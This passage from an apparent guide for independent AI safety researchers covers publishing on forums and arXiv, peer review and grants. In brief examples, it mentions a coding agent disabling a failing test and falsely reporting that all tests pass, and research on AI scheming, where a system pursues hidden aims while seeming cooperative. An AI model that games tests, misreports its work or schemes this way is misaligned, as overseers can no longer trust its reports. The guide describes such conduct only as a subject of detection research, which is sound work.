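Some safety research could also help people build more powerful AI systems or misuse existing ones. For example, a method for finding out why a model fails at long tasks may be equally useful to someone trying to improve its performance on them.

Jay Bailey, an AI safety researcher, wrote up one result in a day or two but withheld it because someone asked. Another group later produced a version that surpassed it, so withholding the result at most delayed the idea, and Bailey lost the chance to be first with it. But the write-up had taken little time, and a delay can be useful. One case can't settle how often people should withhold results, but it suggests asking how soon somebody else is likely to find the same thing.

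Deciding alone whether a result is safe to publish would be a mistake. If five people have the same result and each decides independently, it comes out as soon as the most optimistic of them sees no danger. A researcher who is worried could describe the result in general terms to two people who know the area, and ask who would benefit most from the details. It may be possible to report the finding without the code, or to send the full version only to people who work on defences. Most independent projects don't need these precautions. A replication on a small public model is unlikely to teach an AI company anything it doesn't know, and a newcomer who keeps every idea secret will miss the criticism that would have shown which ones were wrong.

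### Writing for a busy stranger

Strangers decide quickly whether a post is worth ten minutes. LessWrong's moderators make this decision many times a day, and in 2023 they asked new users to say in about three sentences who the post is for and what its main point is. If possible, the author should also mention the strongest evidence at the start. The same advice works for a paper's abstract.

A post about the probe would do better to open with its results than with an explanation that AI agents are becoming common and that overseeing them is important. With invented numbers, the opening might report that the probe caught 61 of 80 cases in which a coding agent had disabled a failing test, and that a classifier reading only the code caught 58. A reader who stopped there would know what the researcher did and could see that the probe's advantage is too small to mean much.

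Examples should come before the general idea. A definition of "covert task substitution" means little to a reader who hasn't seen an agent delete a test and report that all the tests pass. Putting examples first is even more important in theoretical work, where authors often introduce several new terms before using any of them. If the author can't think of an example, the idea may not be clear enough to publish.

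Authors find it hard to notice what a stranger won't understand. One LessWrong contributor dictated about two-thirds of a long series of posts and had Claude tidy up the transcripts. The posts seemed fine at first, but on rereading them, the contributor realised they would make sense to their own self of three months earlier and hardly anyone else, and replaced nearly every sentence by hand. The contributor mostly blamed the dictation, rather than Claude, for leaving out too much. Authors can miss such gaps when an AI draft reads fluently, so it helps to give someone outside the project two minutes with the opening and then ask them what the main claim is.

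Negative results deserve a write-up too, and they often need more detail about the method than positive ones, because the reader has to be able to tell whether the idea failed or only this attempt at it. If a probe found nothing, the researcher should report how many examples there were, how large an effect the experiment could have detected, and whether the same code found a signal where one was known to exist. With only twelve examples, the right conclusion may be that the sample was too small. The title should mention the failure so that people searching for the same idea can find the post.

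### The forums

LessWrong's moderators check a new user's first post or comment before it appears. They reject work that is hard to read, is poorly reasoned, ignores well-known objections, or is too slight for a post of its own. They are stricter about AI than about most subjects because they receive so much on it. In 2023 one moderator suggested that people whose posts about AI had fallen short should read for about 16 hours, spend another 4 thinking about one question they couldn't yet answer, then write up what they found. The reading included a list by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, of reasons to expect disaster, and a response by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano.

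One commenter found this hypocritical, arguing that people on LessWrong complain that academics ignore them for lacking credentials, but turn away newcomers who haven't read LessWrong's own canon, even those with other relevant knowledge. A moderator replied that a community can explain the basics to everyone only while newcomers are few. Another reader wanted the rules to make clear that challenging a basic assumption is welcome, and that the problem is repeating an argument others have already answered. The former accountant with an idea about auditing could therefore state the usual view in a sentence or two, with a link, before explaining what people in AI safety have missed.

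*Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* forbids first-time writers to include AI-written text. Under a newer 2026 policy, established users must put such text in a marked block that names the model. They can use facts, arguments and examples that a model helped them find, as long as they write the text themselves. They can also accept a model's corrections to a few scattered sentences, but if it rewrites several sentences in a row or adds a paragraph, that text must go in a block. An automatic detector rejects posts that look too much like AI writing, including those by established users.

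The moderators' reason is that readers treat a post as its author's testimony. A reader who asks why the author is so confident of a claim isn't helped by learning that a model wrote the sentence and the author doesn't really believe it. Some users objected that the policy treats carefully edited text the same as text that nobody has read. One of them had written several popular posts by dictating a draft and editing a model's version of it. The moderators answered that lightly edited transcription was fine, and that authors who had used more help but stood behind every word could ask for permission to leave out the blocks. People who don't write English fluently can write in their own language and have a model translate the text without improving it.

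An AI agent can submit a post only if a person has put substantial thought and time into the post and vouches for the result, and the main author has to be an existing human account. An agent is exempt if it has good reason to think that little-known information it holds would substantially improve humanity's future, but an ordinary experiment wouldn't qualify.

People who aren't members of the Alignment Forum can reach its readers through LessWrong, because members and moderators can promote LessWrong posts to it. A post has a better chance of being promoted if it makes a self-contained technical point. The EA Forum introduced automatic labels for AI-written text in July 2026. A label may put readers off even if the post stays up, so anyone who writes without AI should keep early drafts in case the software mislabels their work.

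### What arXiv accepts

Some researchers rarely look at the forums, as was clear in the early years of mechanistic interpretability. A paper on arXiv is easier for them to find and cite, but only some kinds of paper are suitable.

*Moderating principles* (2022), by the founding moderator of arXiv's section on computation and language, explains how one moderator decides which papers to accept. An acceptable paper usually asks a specific question and answers it, with enough detail that someone could begin to replicate the work. Systematic reviews of other research and descriptions of datasets that anyone can download are also acceptable. The moderator often rejects short proposals without results and papers whose whole message seems to be "I did a thing", such as building software. A paper showing that a method did not improve on an older one is fine. Papers that combine very distant topics,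 such as a theory of meaning based on quantum gravity, usually fail because the moderator can't tell whether they are scholarship.

These were one person's principles, and arXiv has become stricter since. The moderator didn't require results to be new, interesting or even correct, but arXiv's general rules now allow moderators to decline a paper that lacks originality or significance. Since late 2025, arXiv's computer science section has also required surveys and position papers, which argue for a view, to pass peer review at a journal or conference first. Authors have to send proof, and workshop review doesn't count. 404 Media reported that arXiv was receiving hundreds of review articles a month and AI had made them easy to produce. arXiv's official position is that the rule isn't new, because it had never promised to take such papers and had only let moderators accept good ones.

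The change matters a lot for alignment and governance, where much of the work is argument. An essay on why companies should let outsiders test their models is a position paper, but a study of how 40 companies' policies deal with outside testing probably isn't, since The Decoder reports that ordinary research papers are unaffected, including those on technology's effects on society. A theorist has a better chance with a paper that states a precise question and answers it than with one that recommends a new way of thinking. If the work is an opinion piece, presenting it as something else is likely to waste a submission, and a forum post would probably reach more of the right readers.

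### Finding an endorser

Since 21 January 2026, arXiv has required first-time submitters to get an endorsement from an established author in their field. Previously, an email address from a university or other reputable research institution was enough (Library Learning Space, 2026). Independent researchers without such an address already needed an endorser, so the change mainly affects people who have one. It may still affect independents indirectly, because more newcomers are now asking the same people for endorsements.

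Ralph Wijers, who then chaired arXiv's editorial council, said the rule was mostly meant to discourage "very junior, unskilled people" from submitting rubbish. It also makes submitting harder for skilled people without connections. That month, one independent researcher complained to arXiv that the system was unfair and suggested a provisional route in which arXiv itself would review the submission. The researcher also disclosed a disability and asked for an accommodation, but arXiv replied that it could not make exceptions.

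*Math Endorsement*, arXiv's guide for mathematicians, describes a procedure that is much the same in other subjects:

1. Start a submission and choose the category. arXiv then sends an email with a link for endorsers.
2. Look up the arXiv papers that your own paper cites and builds on.
3. At the bottom of each abstract page, click "Which of these authors are endorsers?"
4. Write to one eligible person, forward the link, and attach the paper or a link to a scholarly profile. One positive endorsement is enough for a category.

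arXiv considers it inappropriate to write to large numbers of endorsers at once or to ask the same person repeatedly. An endorser must have written a certain number of papers in the area, and arXiv counts only those submitted between three months and five years ago. A famous researcher who now mostly manages other people may therefore be ineligible, while a doctoral student with several recent papers could qualify.

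The best person to ask for an arXiv endorsement is someone who has already criticised the plan or the draft, because they know the work. arXiv advises authors to choose someone they know personally if they can. Otherwise, a short message could explain what the work found and which of the endorser's papers it builds on. It also helps to mention that endorsers don't have to verify every equation, since someone who thinks they do is more likely to ignore the request. They only need to know the author or look at the paper, and to check that the paper suits the subject and that the author knows the basics of the field.

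Some endorsers ask for more than arXiv does. One established author wants the full draft and runs it through an automated AI review before deciding. Endorsers who look at a paper and decide not to endorse it are supposed to tell arXiv, which records a negative vote, so obvious problems are worth fixing before asking anyone.

If a co-author already has an arXiv endorsement, that person can submit the paper instead, but this isn't a good reason to add a co-author who contributed nothing. An endorsement doesn't guarantee acceptance, since arXiv's moderators still have to approve the paper.

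### Bans and monthly limits

arXiv allows authors to use AI in their research and writing. They have to report any significant use, can't list a model as an author, and are responsible for everything in the paper. In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, an emeritus professor of computer science who works on arXiv's moderation, announced a one-year ban for authors who leave incontrovertible evidence that they didn't check a model's output. His examples, which 404 Media quoted, included invented references and a model's note telling the author to replace made-up numbers in a table with real ones.

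One such paper is enough for a ban, although a section chair has to confirm the evidence and authors can appeal, according to TNW. After the year-long ban, arXiv accepts new papers from those authors only once they have passed peer review. CERN Courier (2026) reports that arXiv typically lifts this restriction after three peer-reviewed submissions. That could take an independent researcher several years, so the restriction may last much longer than the ban. Co-authors are responsible too, so each should check the references even if somebody else wrote that part.

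Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that research-integrity experts welcomed the policy but doubted that arXiv could enforce it on so many papers. An author can avoid the problem in an afternoon by opening every reference to confirm that it exists and supports the claim, searching the source files for leftover comments from a model, and recalculating the numbers in the tables from the data.

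Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has also limited each person to submitting two papers per calendar month across all its categories. A paper counts even if the moderators reject it, as 闻乐 explains, but not if the submitter deletes it before arXiv announces it. It counts only toward the submitter's limit, not the co-authors'. arXiv makes no exception for conference deadlines. It also allows no more than three active submissions at a time.

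Hardly any independent researcher finishes more than two good papers a month, so the limit should cause little trouble. It might even help, since Dietterich said a small group of authors took up so much of the moderators' time that other people's papers could be delayed by days or weeks. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out how fast people can reasonably write papers with AI. The limit hasn't reduced total submissions so far. arXiv received a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Anyone who needs a paper online by a certain date, for example to cite it in a grant application, should submit it several weeks ahead.

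### If arXiv isn't an option

A researcher who can't find an arXiv endorser, or whose paper is the wrong kind for arXiv, can publish elsewhere. *Moderating principles* recommends Zenodo, an open repository for work from any field, for papers that don't belong in arXiv's computer science section. Zenodo gives each paper a permanent identifier that others can cite. But few people in AI safety browse it for new research, so the author will need to post a summary on a forum and send the link to likely readers.

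SocArXiv, a preprint server for the social sciences, might suit some empirical work on AI governance, but it has also struggled with the large number of AI papers. Cohen (2026), its director, writes that it stopped taking new papers about AI in November 2025 to relieve its moderators. For about three months it turned away papers on models and theories about the future of AI, and accepted some empirical social research on AI case by case. It has since published an AI policy, which is worth reading before formatting a paper for the server.

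## Peer review for an author without an affiliation

### What reviewers add to forum comments

Neither an arXiv endorser nor a forum moderator has to check whether a paper's conclusions are right. A journal or conference asks several researchers to read the whole paper, point out its faults and recommend whether to publish it. *An alignment journal features and policies*, which sets out plans for a new journal, argues that online feedback is very uneven and that only the most popular work gets deep expert review. An unknown author's first post is unlikely to be that popular.

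Peer review also gives a verdict that strangers recognise. An employer who never reads LessWrong may not know what 60 upvotes mean, but probably knows that ICML rejects most of the papers submitted to it.

Reviewers' comments can be disappointing, though. A commenter on *The case for a journal of AI alignment*, an earlier proposal, had a few physics publications and said that the only useful feedback from any reviewer had been about a typo. Reviewers in computer science are unpaid and overworked, and according to Transformer, so many pass the job to ChatGPT that ICML added a statement to its ethics page condemning the practice. Someone who has followed the project since the planning stage may well give better criticism, so it is worth getting their comments as well as peer review.

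The main drawback of peer review is the time it takes. Hobbhahn told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, and that preparing the paper and answering reviewers adds more work. Journals with open-access fees typically charge $1,000 to $5,000 per paper, but independent researchers can avoid these fees by submitting to good venues that charge nothing. Conferences usually expect an author to register and present the paper, which can mean an expensive trip.

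### Whether AI safety relies too much on its own forums

Some people think AI safety researchers should submit far more of their work to outside reviewers. Transformer describes a field with its own training programmes, funders and forums, in which many researchers are also friends, housemates or partners. It quotes a paper about research on scheming, in which an AI system pursues hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. The paper warns that this research could repeat the mistakes of scientists who, 50 years ago, thought they had taught apes language. Most of the claims come from a small, overlapping group of authors who already expected dangerous AI and so may read too much into ambiguous behaviour.

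David Krueger, now a professor in Montreal, wrote in 2023 that AI safety researchers outside universities gave three reasons for not publishing at machine-learning venues: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write such papers, and they were too busy. None of these is a reason to think outside reviewers would have found nothing wrong with their work.

Defenders reply that academic review is too slow and rewards the wrong questions. Hobbhahn compares three months at the frontier of AI to three years elsewhere. *An alignment journal features and policies* criticizes machine-learning conferences for overemphasizing short-term capabilities and often not supporting work outside conventional computer science. A reader replying to Transformer was much harsher, arguing that academics spend years on tiny, predictable advances because grant committees approve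 those.

Other readers thought the criticism was out of date. One said that most participants in the MATS fellowship now publish at a main conference, and that the rest do work academics don't find interesting. Another doubted that a fair comparison would show academia to be less insular. But someone who runs an AI safety programme agreed with the critics that the field spends too little time checking its reasoning and assumptions.

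Nobody seems to have compared how often forum posts and reviewed papers turn out to be wrong, so it is hard to say how much harm the lack of review does. Speed isn't a very convincing reason to avoid peer review, because an author can post a preprint today and submit it next week. The argument about the wrong questions is better, because a theorist may struggle to find a conference whose reviewers know the subject, and could get a rejection that has little to do with the work's quality.

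Insularity is a bigger problem for strangers than for people inside the network. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was choosing people for a new team, told Transformer that dealing with someone he already knows is much easier than vetting "literally a random person from the internet". A venue that finds the reviewers is also more useful to an author who can't get good criticism by messaging friends.

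### Comparing the venues

A workshop is the easiest place to start, since workshops accept unfinished results and attendees are likely to care about the topic. Most workshops don't count as formal publication, so the author can submit a fuller version elsewhere, but the workshop paper also counts for less on a CV. *An alignment journal features and policies* describes workshops' quality filters as poor.

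Main conferences are more prestigious but have fixed deadlines. In recent years ICML's has been in late January, NeurIPS's in May and ICLR's in late September, though authors should check the current call for papers. Conferences also recruit some reviewers from the people who submit, so an author may have to review several other papers. Many conferences use the website OpenReview, where authors without an institutional email address should register early. Algorithmic Learning Theory's *Submission instructions* for its October 2026 deadline warn that new profiles without an institutional address can take up to two weeks to approve, while profiles with one are activated automatically.

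Rolling journals accept papers at any time. One of them, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), is free and hides authors' names from reviewers, who judge mainly whether the evidence supports the claims and whether some of the journal's readers would be interested. This makes TMLR a good choice for a careful paper with a modest or negative result. A conference reviewer may find the probe's small advantage over the simpler classifier unimpressive, but a paper that claims only that advantage could still suit TMLR.

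The Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026) began taking papers year-round on 29 October. It covers reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and aims to decide within eight weeks but doesn't guarantee it. Accepted papers are presented at the next Reinforcement Learning Conference. For the 2027 conference, a paper will probably have to be accepted by about May. The journal expects a rush eight to ten weeks before the cut-off, so submitting by February would be safer.

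The newest option is the Alignment Journal, which was announced as open to everyone on 22 October (MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues, 2026, *The Alignment Journal*). It pays its reviewers and publishes each paper with a summary of the reviews. As planned, a reviewer writes this summary, which covers the paper's strengths, weaknesses and likely audience, and authors who can't accept the wording may withdraw.

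The journal has a narrow scope. According to *The alignment journal organization personnel and scope*, a paper should make a claim that would still matter without its particular model, dataset or benchmark. The editors decline most benchmark papers without review, as well as interpretability papers that report findings about a model but make no formal claim about what such findings can establish. They would therefore probably decline the paper on the probe, and they are currently unlikely to review work on AI governance. They do want impossibility theorems, refutations of published results, and failed attempts to formalise an idea if the author can explain the failure, so the former software engineer who spent a year on optimisation might have had something to submit.

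Authors must first post a preprint under their own names on arXiv or one of a few other servers. arXiv only accepts position papers that have already passed peer review, but the journal makes exceptions for papers that the appropriate server doesn't allow.

| Venue | When to submit | Time to a decision | Main costs | Best for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop | Usually a few months before the event | Often a month or two | Registration and travel | A first or unfinished result |
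| Main conference | One deadline a year | Three months or more | Registration, travel and often reviewing | A finished paper with a clear advance |
| TMLR | Any time | Usually a few months | No fee | A careful paper with a modest result |
| Reinforcement Learning Journal | Any time | Eight weeks, if all goes well | Attending the conference | Reinforcement learning |
| Alignment Journal | Any time | Too new to say | No author fee planned | Theory and general claims about alignment |

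For most people's first empirical paper, a workshop followed by TMLR seems sensible. The workshop gives them a deadline and an audience, and they can fix any problems it reveals before submitting to TMLR. Under the plan for the probe, the full draft is due on 28 May, which is probably too late for NeurIPS itself but well before its workshop deadlines, usually in late summer. Someone who needs a main-conference paper for a doctoral application has a reason to submit to a main conference straight away. A theorist could go straight to the Alignment Journal, although publication there won't yet mean much to people outside the field. Its founders said in *An alignment journal coming soon* that they hoped eventually to publish papers about a month after submission, but not at first.

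Independent researchers can also learn by reviewing. The Alignment Journal lists the papers under review on its website and lets people nominate themselves as reviewers, though the editors judge whether each volunteer has the expertise. Soon after the journal opened, all four papers listed needed at least one more reviewer. One payment scheme in its early plans would pay $600 for an ordinary review of a 20-page paper if the reviewer finished a week early.

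### Whether reviewers favour famous names

In single-blind review, unlike double-blind review, reviewers can see who wrote the paper. *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) compared the two at a conference on web search and data mining. Each paper had four reviewers, two of whom could see the authors' names and affiliations. Those two reviewers' odds of recommending a paper were 1.63 times as high if it came from a famous author, 1.58 times if it came from a top university and 2.10 times if it came from a top company.

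These figures multiply odds, not probabilities. Suppose a reviewer who can't see the names has a 20% chance of recommending a paper. The odds are 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25. If the authors work at a top company and the reviewer knows it, the odds rise to 0.25 × 2.10 = 0.525, which is a probability of 0.525 / 1.525 ≈ 34%. Reviewers who could see the names also bid to review 22% fewer papers and preferred those from top institutions.

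In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) found a much larger effect using a single paper. Vernon Smith, an economist with a Nobel prize and about 54,000 citations, had written it with Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher with 42 citations. The editor of a finance journal invited 3,299 researchers to review it, and 534 sent in reports. Some saw only Smith's name, some only Inoua's, and some neither. Huber and colleagues compared the 313 reports from people whose invitation had mentioned no author, so that a name could not have affected who agreed to review.

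| Name on the paper | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 65% | 10% |
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Smith | 23% | 59% |

Smith's name also made it easier to find reviewers. Of the people who replied to an invitation naming him, 38.5% agreed to review, compared with 30.7% when the invitation named no author and 28.5% when it named Inoua. The difference between the last two figures was too small to show that an unknown name puts reviewers off.

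The 17-percentage-point gain that an unknown author appears to get from anonymity doesn't account for who chose to review. People who agreed after seeing Inoua's name in the invitation were milder reviewers than those who agreed after an anonymous invitation. Once Huber and colleagues adjusted for this, double-blind review still seemed to help Inoua, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. Smith's advantage remained large. The experiment used only one paper, in finance. Both authors worked at the same university, so it measured the effect of fame, not of lacking an affiliation.

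Studies of real conferences also suggest that hiding names helps less than one might hope. Information Matters' *Does Double-blind Peer Review Reduce Bias?* describes a computing conference that started hiding names in 2018. Ratings for the most-cited third of research groups fell moderately, but probably not enough to change many decisions, and ratings for the least-cited third didn't rise. But in *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?*, Seeber and Bacchelli (2017) found that, among 71 computing conferences, those where reviewers saw the names had relatively few newcomers. These conferences may differ in other ways too, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment.

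Anonymity is also incomplete when the paper is already online. Huber and colleagues kept theirs off the internet until they had finished, but most AI papers appear on arXiv first. Adam Gleave, who runs the research nonprofit FAR.AI, told Transformer that people have usually seen the big papers on Twitter before the conference. Reviewers are therefore more likely to recognise a famous laboratory's paper than an unknown author's, so the laboratory keeps some of the advantage that anonymity should remove.

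An independent researcher choosing between equally suitable venues should pick a double-blind one. Delaying the preprint for months to stay anonymous probably isn't worth it, since early comments from readers are more likely to help than anonymity is. The author should check the venue's rules on preprints and remove names from the submitted file and any linked code. Where names are visible, "independent researcher" is a better affiliation than an institute whose only member is the author.

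The Alignment Journal can't offer this protection because it requires a public preprint with the author's name on it. Paying its reviewers may make them read more carefully but won't necessarily make them less biased. One commenter on *An alignment journal coming soon* suggested that authors stake money to discourage junk submissions, and later suggested requiring this only of those who called themselves independent. Someone replied to the original idea by pointing out that *Quantum*, a physics journal, waives its fee of about $700 for almost anyone who asks and still hasn't been overrun with bad papers.

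### How much depends on luck

NeurIPS has twice tested what happens when two committees judge the same paper. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) describes the first experiment, in 2014, when the organisers chose 170 of the 1,678 submissions and randomly divided the reviewers into two groups. Both groups reviewed those papers independently, and the conference accepted any that either group recommended.

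The organisers repeated this on a larger scale in 2021, with 10% of that year's submissions. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report that the committees disagreed about 23% of the papers. Much as in 2014, about half the accepted papers would have been different if the conference had run the process again. The overall disagreement rate is lower because most submissions get rejected, so two committees can agree on a lot of papers without agreeing on which ones are good.

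To see how these figures fit together, imagine 1,000 papers, of which each committee accepts 230. If they disagree about 230 papers in total, the numbers are:

| | Second committee accepts | Second committee rejects |
|---|---|---|
| First committee accepts | 115 | 115 |
| First committee rejects | 115 | 655 |

The second committee would have rejected half of the papers the first accepted. Still, the two would have agreed on accepting 115 papers, compared with about 53 if each had picked 230 at random, so the reviewers were clearly responding to real differences between the papers. The second committee would have accepted 115 of the 770 papers the first rejected, or 15%, compared with 50% of those the first accepted. A rejected paper is therefore probably weaker than an accepted one, but some rejected papers were unlucky.

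Beygelzimer and colleagues also concluded that accepting fewer papers would make the results more arbitrary. This makes sense if reviewers can recognise poor papers more reliably than they can choose between good ones.

More recent evidence from another field is similar. In a study summarised in UKSG's *Blinded versus unblinded review* (2025), Tim Pleskac and three colleagues compared single- and double-blind review of the same conference's submissions. According to INFORMS's *Does Hiding Author Names Make Science Fairer?*, most papers that got top ratings in one system did not get them in the other. Hiding the names may explain some of this, but the NeurIPS results suggest that reviewers would have disagreed a lot anyway.

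### What to do after a rejection

The author should usually wait a day or two before deciding what the reviews mean, then sort the comments by what they would require. Suppose one of three reviewers of the probe paper notices that some test examples also appear in the training data. This could invalidate the main result, so the author should check immediately and, if the reviewer is right, correct the preprint and any forum post as well as the submission.

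The next reviewer complains that nobody tried the probe on an untrained model, although the results are in an appendix. The reviewer is wrong, but other readers will probably miss the results too, and moving them to the main text takes ten minutes. The third reviewer thinks an improvement of three cases in 80 is too small to matter. Rewriting won't fix that, but a larger test might show whether the improvement is real, or the author could choose a venue that doesn't require a big improvement.

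Because reviewers vary so much, an author shouldn't rebuild a paper to satisfy one person's taste, but a specific error is just as serious if only one reviewer noticed it. If a comment is hard to interpret, someone who works in the area can often tell whether it reflects a common objection. An author who has changed a paper a lot could also pay for a specialised AI review before submitting it again. *An alignment journal features and policies* mentions one service, Refine.ink, that costs $30 to $50 per paper and produces better reports than ordinary chatbots.

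Some venues let authors resubmit a rejected paper quickly. The Reinforcement Learning Journal only accepts or rejects papers, but after a rejection, authors can usually resubmit as soon as they have addressed every concern the editor raised and listed the changes in a letter. If the paper needs major work, the editor may require a six-month wait. At a conference, authors normally have to start again with new reviewers, who may object to things the previous ones liked.

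Each new attempt can take several months, so it helps to set a limit in advance. If a revised paper had a 25% chance each time and the decisions were independent, three attempts would give it a 1 − 0.75³ ≈ 58% chance of acceptance. The true figure is probably lower, because any remaining faults will hurt the paper every time. After two rejections from main conferences for lack of importance, a third attempt at the same kind of venue is hard to justify unless the author has a new result. TMLR may still take the paper, and if it is already on arXiv, people can read and use it in the meantime.

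## Grants and fellowships

Three attempts to publish a paper can easily take a year, and the author needs money to live on in the meantime. A grant gives an independent researcher money and usually little else. A fellowship adds a mentor and colleagues, but it lasts only a few months and most applicants don't get in.

### What evaluators look for

Wentworth guessed in 2021 that most people who can clearly explain their strategy get funding. At the time, the Long-Term Future Fund had too few good projects to support. Competition has probably increased since then. Zvi Mowshowitz has recommended grants several times for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another large funder of AI safety work. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (2025), Mowshowitz describes struggling to find worthy applications in 2021, finding plenty in 2024 and seeing even more good ones in 2025. Applicants still need a clear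 strategy, but many of their competitors will have one too.

Evaluators are also short of time. Mowshowitz worked well beyond the required hours and still couldn't seriously investigate every exciting application, so he had to rely partly on heuristics. An obvious one is whether someone the evaluator trusts has vouched for the applicant. FAR.AI's *Grantmaking* page says its programme for academics and independent researchers only considers people nominated by experts with a strong track record, because it can't evaluate more. When MATS chose which fellows could stay for a four-month extension in 2024, it considered mentors' endorsements, whether the fellows had secured outside funding, and research plans that alumni and contractors had assessed.

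A good referee for an independent researcher is someone who criticised the plan early and saw how the researcher responded. Such a referee can describe how the researcher works, which a famous acquaintance may not be able to do. Applicants without one can rely more on public work, such as a replication with clean code or a short post on a failed pilot.

Evaluators may also give more weight to the person than to the plan. Astral Codex Ten's *Anima, Bicameral* discusses a proposal by the neuroscientist Erik Hoel to build AI systems that are very unlikely to be conscious. It finds only three plans, all sketchy and facing immense obstacles, but takes the proposal seriously because Hoel is smart, hard-working and oddly confident of success. But Hoel already had a scientific career and a well-known blog, and a newcomer with an equally sketchy plan would probably be turned down.

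The size of the request matters too. Some grantmakers compare each project with a grant they would only just make. If that grant is $30,000 and an applicant asks for $90,000, they consider whether the project is better than three such grants. An applicant with little work to show could ask for just enough to run a pilot, which wouldn't need to be nearly as valuable to get funded.

### What the money covers and how long it lasts

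A personal grant mostly pays for living costs, and can also cover computing, model fees, a desk and travel. Suppose the researcher with the invented probe needs $4,000 a month for six months of work and two months to find a job or another grant, which comes to $32,000. If a quarter of the income goes on tax, the researcher has to ask for 32,000 / 0.75 ≈ $42,700. Another $5,000 for computing and one conference brings the request to about $47,700. Tax rules for grants differ between countries, so checking them before settling on a figure is worthwhile.

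The two extra months affect when the researcher has to apply again. Lightcone Commons, a new platform through which several funders give grants together, aims to announce decisions about every three months. Applications close two months before each announcement, and successful applicants should have their money within a month after it. Someone who applies just before the deadline therefore waits about three months for the money, and someone who just misses it waits about six.

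The project on the probe ends on 2 July 2027. If Lightcone Commons keeps to its schedule, a researcher whose money runs out that day has to apply by about 22 February, with only the January pilot to show. A researcher with two months' money in reserve can apply by about 22 May, after finishing all the experiments, and receive the grant by late August.

### The change of August 2026

In August 2026 the Long-Term Future Fund, which had been the best-known source of grants for independent researchers, announced that it was closing. Since 2017 it had made more than 820 grants totaling just under $35 million, averaging about $43,000.

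Caleb Parikh, who led the Long-Term Future Fund, gave the reasons for closing it in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. There were few other AI safety funders in 2017, but several now make many grants of the same kind, and the fund's managers thought other work was more valuable. Parikh also mentioned that grants to individuals could be legally complex, and that these and other unusual grants took a disproportionate amount of time and created risks for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that housed the fund. An individual may therefore be more trouble to pay than an organisation receiving the same amount, which is a reason to answer questions about paperwork quickly.

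EA Funds, the charity's grantmaking arm, launched the Transformative AI Fund at the same time, with a new full-time team. According to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* page, grants are typically between $10,000 and $150,000 and rarely exceed $300,000. Individuals can apply at any time. The fund mainly supports technical safety and governance, along with training and forecasting. It covers biosecurity and nuclear weapons only where they overlap with AI.

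The new fund started with about $1 million, enough for about 23 grants of the old fund's average size, and is trying to raise much more. Giving What We Can, which advises donors on where to give, explains in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* that its recommendation of the old fund can't carry over to the new one because the team and scope are different. It plans to evaluate the new fund in early 2027. Until then, the fund may find it harder to raise money, and strong applicants might get nothing for that reason alone. EA Funds warned that responses would be slower in the first few months. Its first quarterly report, due by the end of 2026, should include figures on response times.

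Lightcone Commons is the other main change. Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation that runs LessWrong, launched it in August with a planned first round of $15 million to $25 million. Participants included Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the Long-Term Future Fund, which put in much of its remaining money.

Evaluators rank the projects they would fund, and funders decide which evaluators to follow and how far. When several funders want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. For example, if one is giving $3 million and another $1 million, and both want a researcher to get $40,000, the first pays $30,000 and the second $10,000. No funder can veto another's grant, so an applicant can succeed with one enthusiastic evaluator even if the others think the project is hopeless. This should help people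 with unusual research agendas.

Evaluators don't have to read every application. They receive 2% of the money that funders allocate through them, or $600 on a $30,000 grant, which doesn't pay for many hours of an expert's attention. Naming the research area and the main claim in the first lines can therefore help the right evaluator notice the application.

Lightcone Commons has published a report on what it funded in its first round. Potential applicants can check it for grants to individuals with projects like theirs. Individuals were competing with many established groups, judging by Astral Codex Ten's remark that two organisations stood out from "the usual protest groups and think tanks".

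One commenter on the old fund's announcement was concerned about conflicts of interest. Lightcone had waived its fees on the fund's contribution because Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's managers, had started the platform. The commenter thought bias in choosing grantees mattered more than fees, since in such a small field many grantees would be friends or former colleagues of the people giving the money. The commenter thought this seemed inevitable, and acceptable if people admit it. But it gives unknown applicants another reason to meet people in the field before applying.

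### Where individuals can apply

Lightcone Commons asks applicants on its *Apply for funding* page what they are working on, what they would do with the money, and who is involved, along with some logistical details. Applicants can keep editing their answers after submitting, so the researcher with the probe could add the January results. If an individual's work counts as charitable, Lightcone Commons arranges fiscal sponsorship, meaning a charity handles the grant for them. It warns that sending money to Russia or India is almost impossible.

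Evaluators, funders and the people they consult can see an application and may make it public that someone applied. This matters for anyone who hasn't told their employer that they're applying. Applicants shouldn't submit both a six-month and a twelve-month version of one project, because different funders might choose different versions.

Researchers can also apply through the Epistemics Fund, which the nonprofit Ought sponsors. These applications also enter the standard round, according to Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund* page. The deadline for the January 2027 decisions was probably in late November, so someone who applies now should expect an answer around April. Individual grantmakers with their own budgets sometimes fund projects sooner.

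Smaller sums are available elsewhere. In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 441* announced a $1 million round on grantmaking.ai, with grants of $5,000 to $50,000 for projects that reduce existential risk from AI. On Manifund, donors entrust budgets to regrantors, who publicly choose projects to fund and often explain why. Four regrantors gave Apart Research a total of $115,000, including $100,000 from one of them.

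The Alignment Project, a research fund created by the UK AI Security Institute, makes much larger grants, typically £50,000 to £1 million, according to BusinessToday's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. In the first round, the institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, shortlisted 101 and chose 60. An independent researcher should ask whether individuals are eligible before writing a proposal, or apply with someone at a university.

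| Funder | Usual grant | When to apply | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI Fund | $10,000 to $150,000 | Any time | New team, little money at first |
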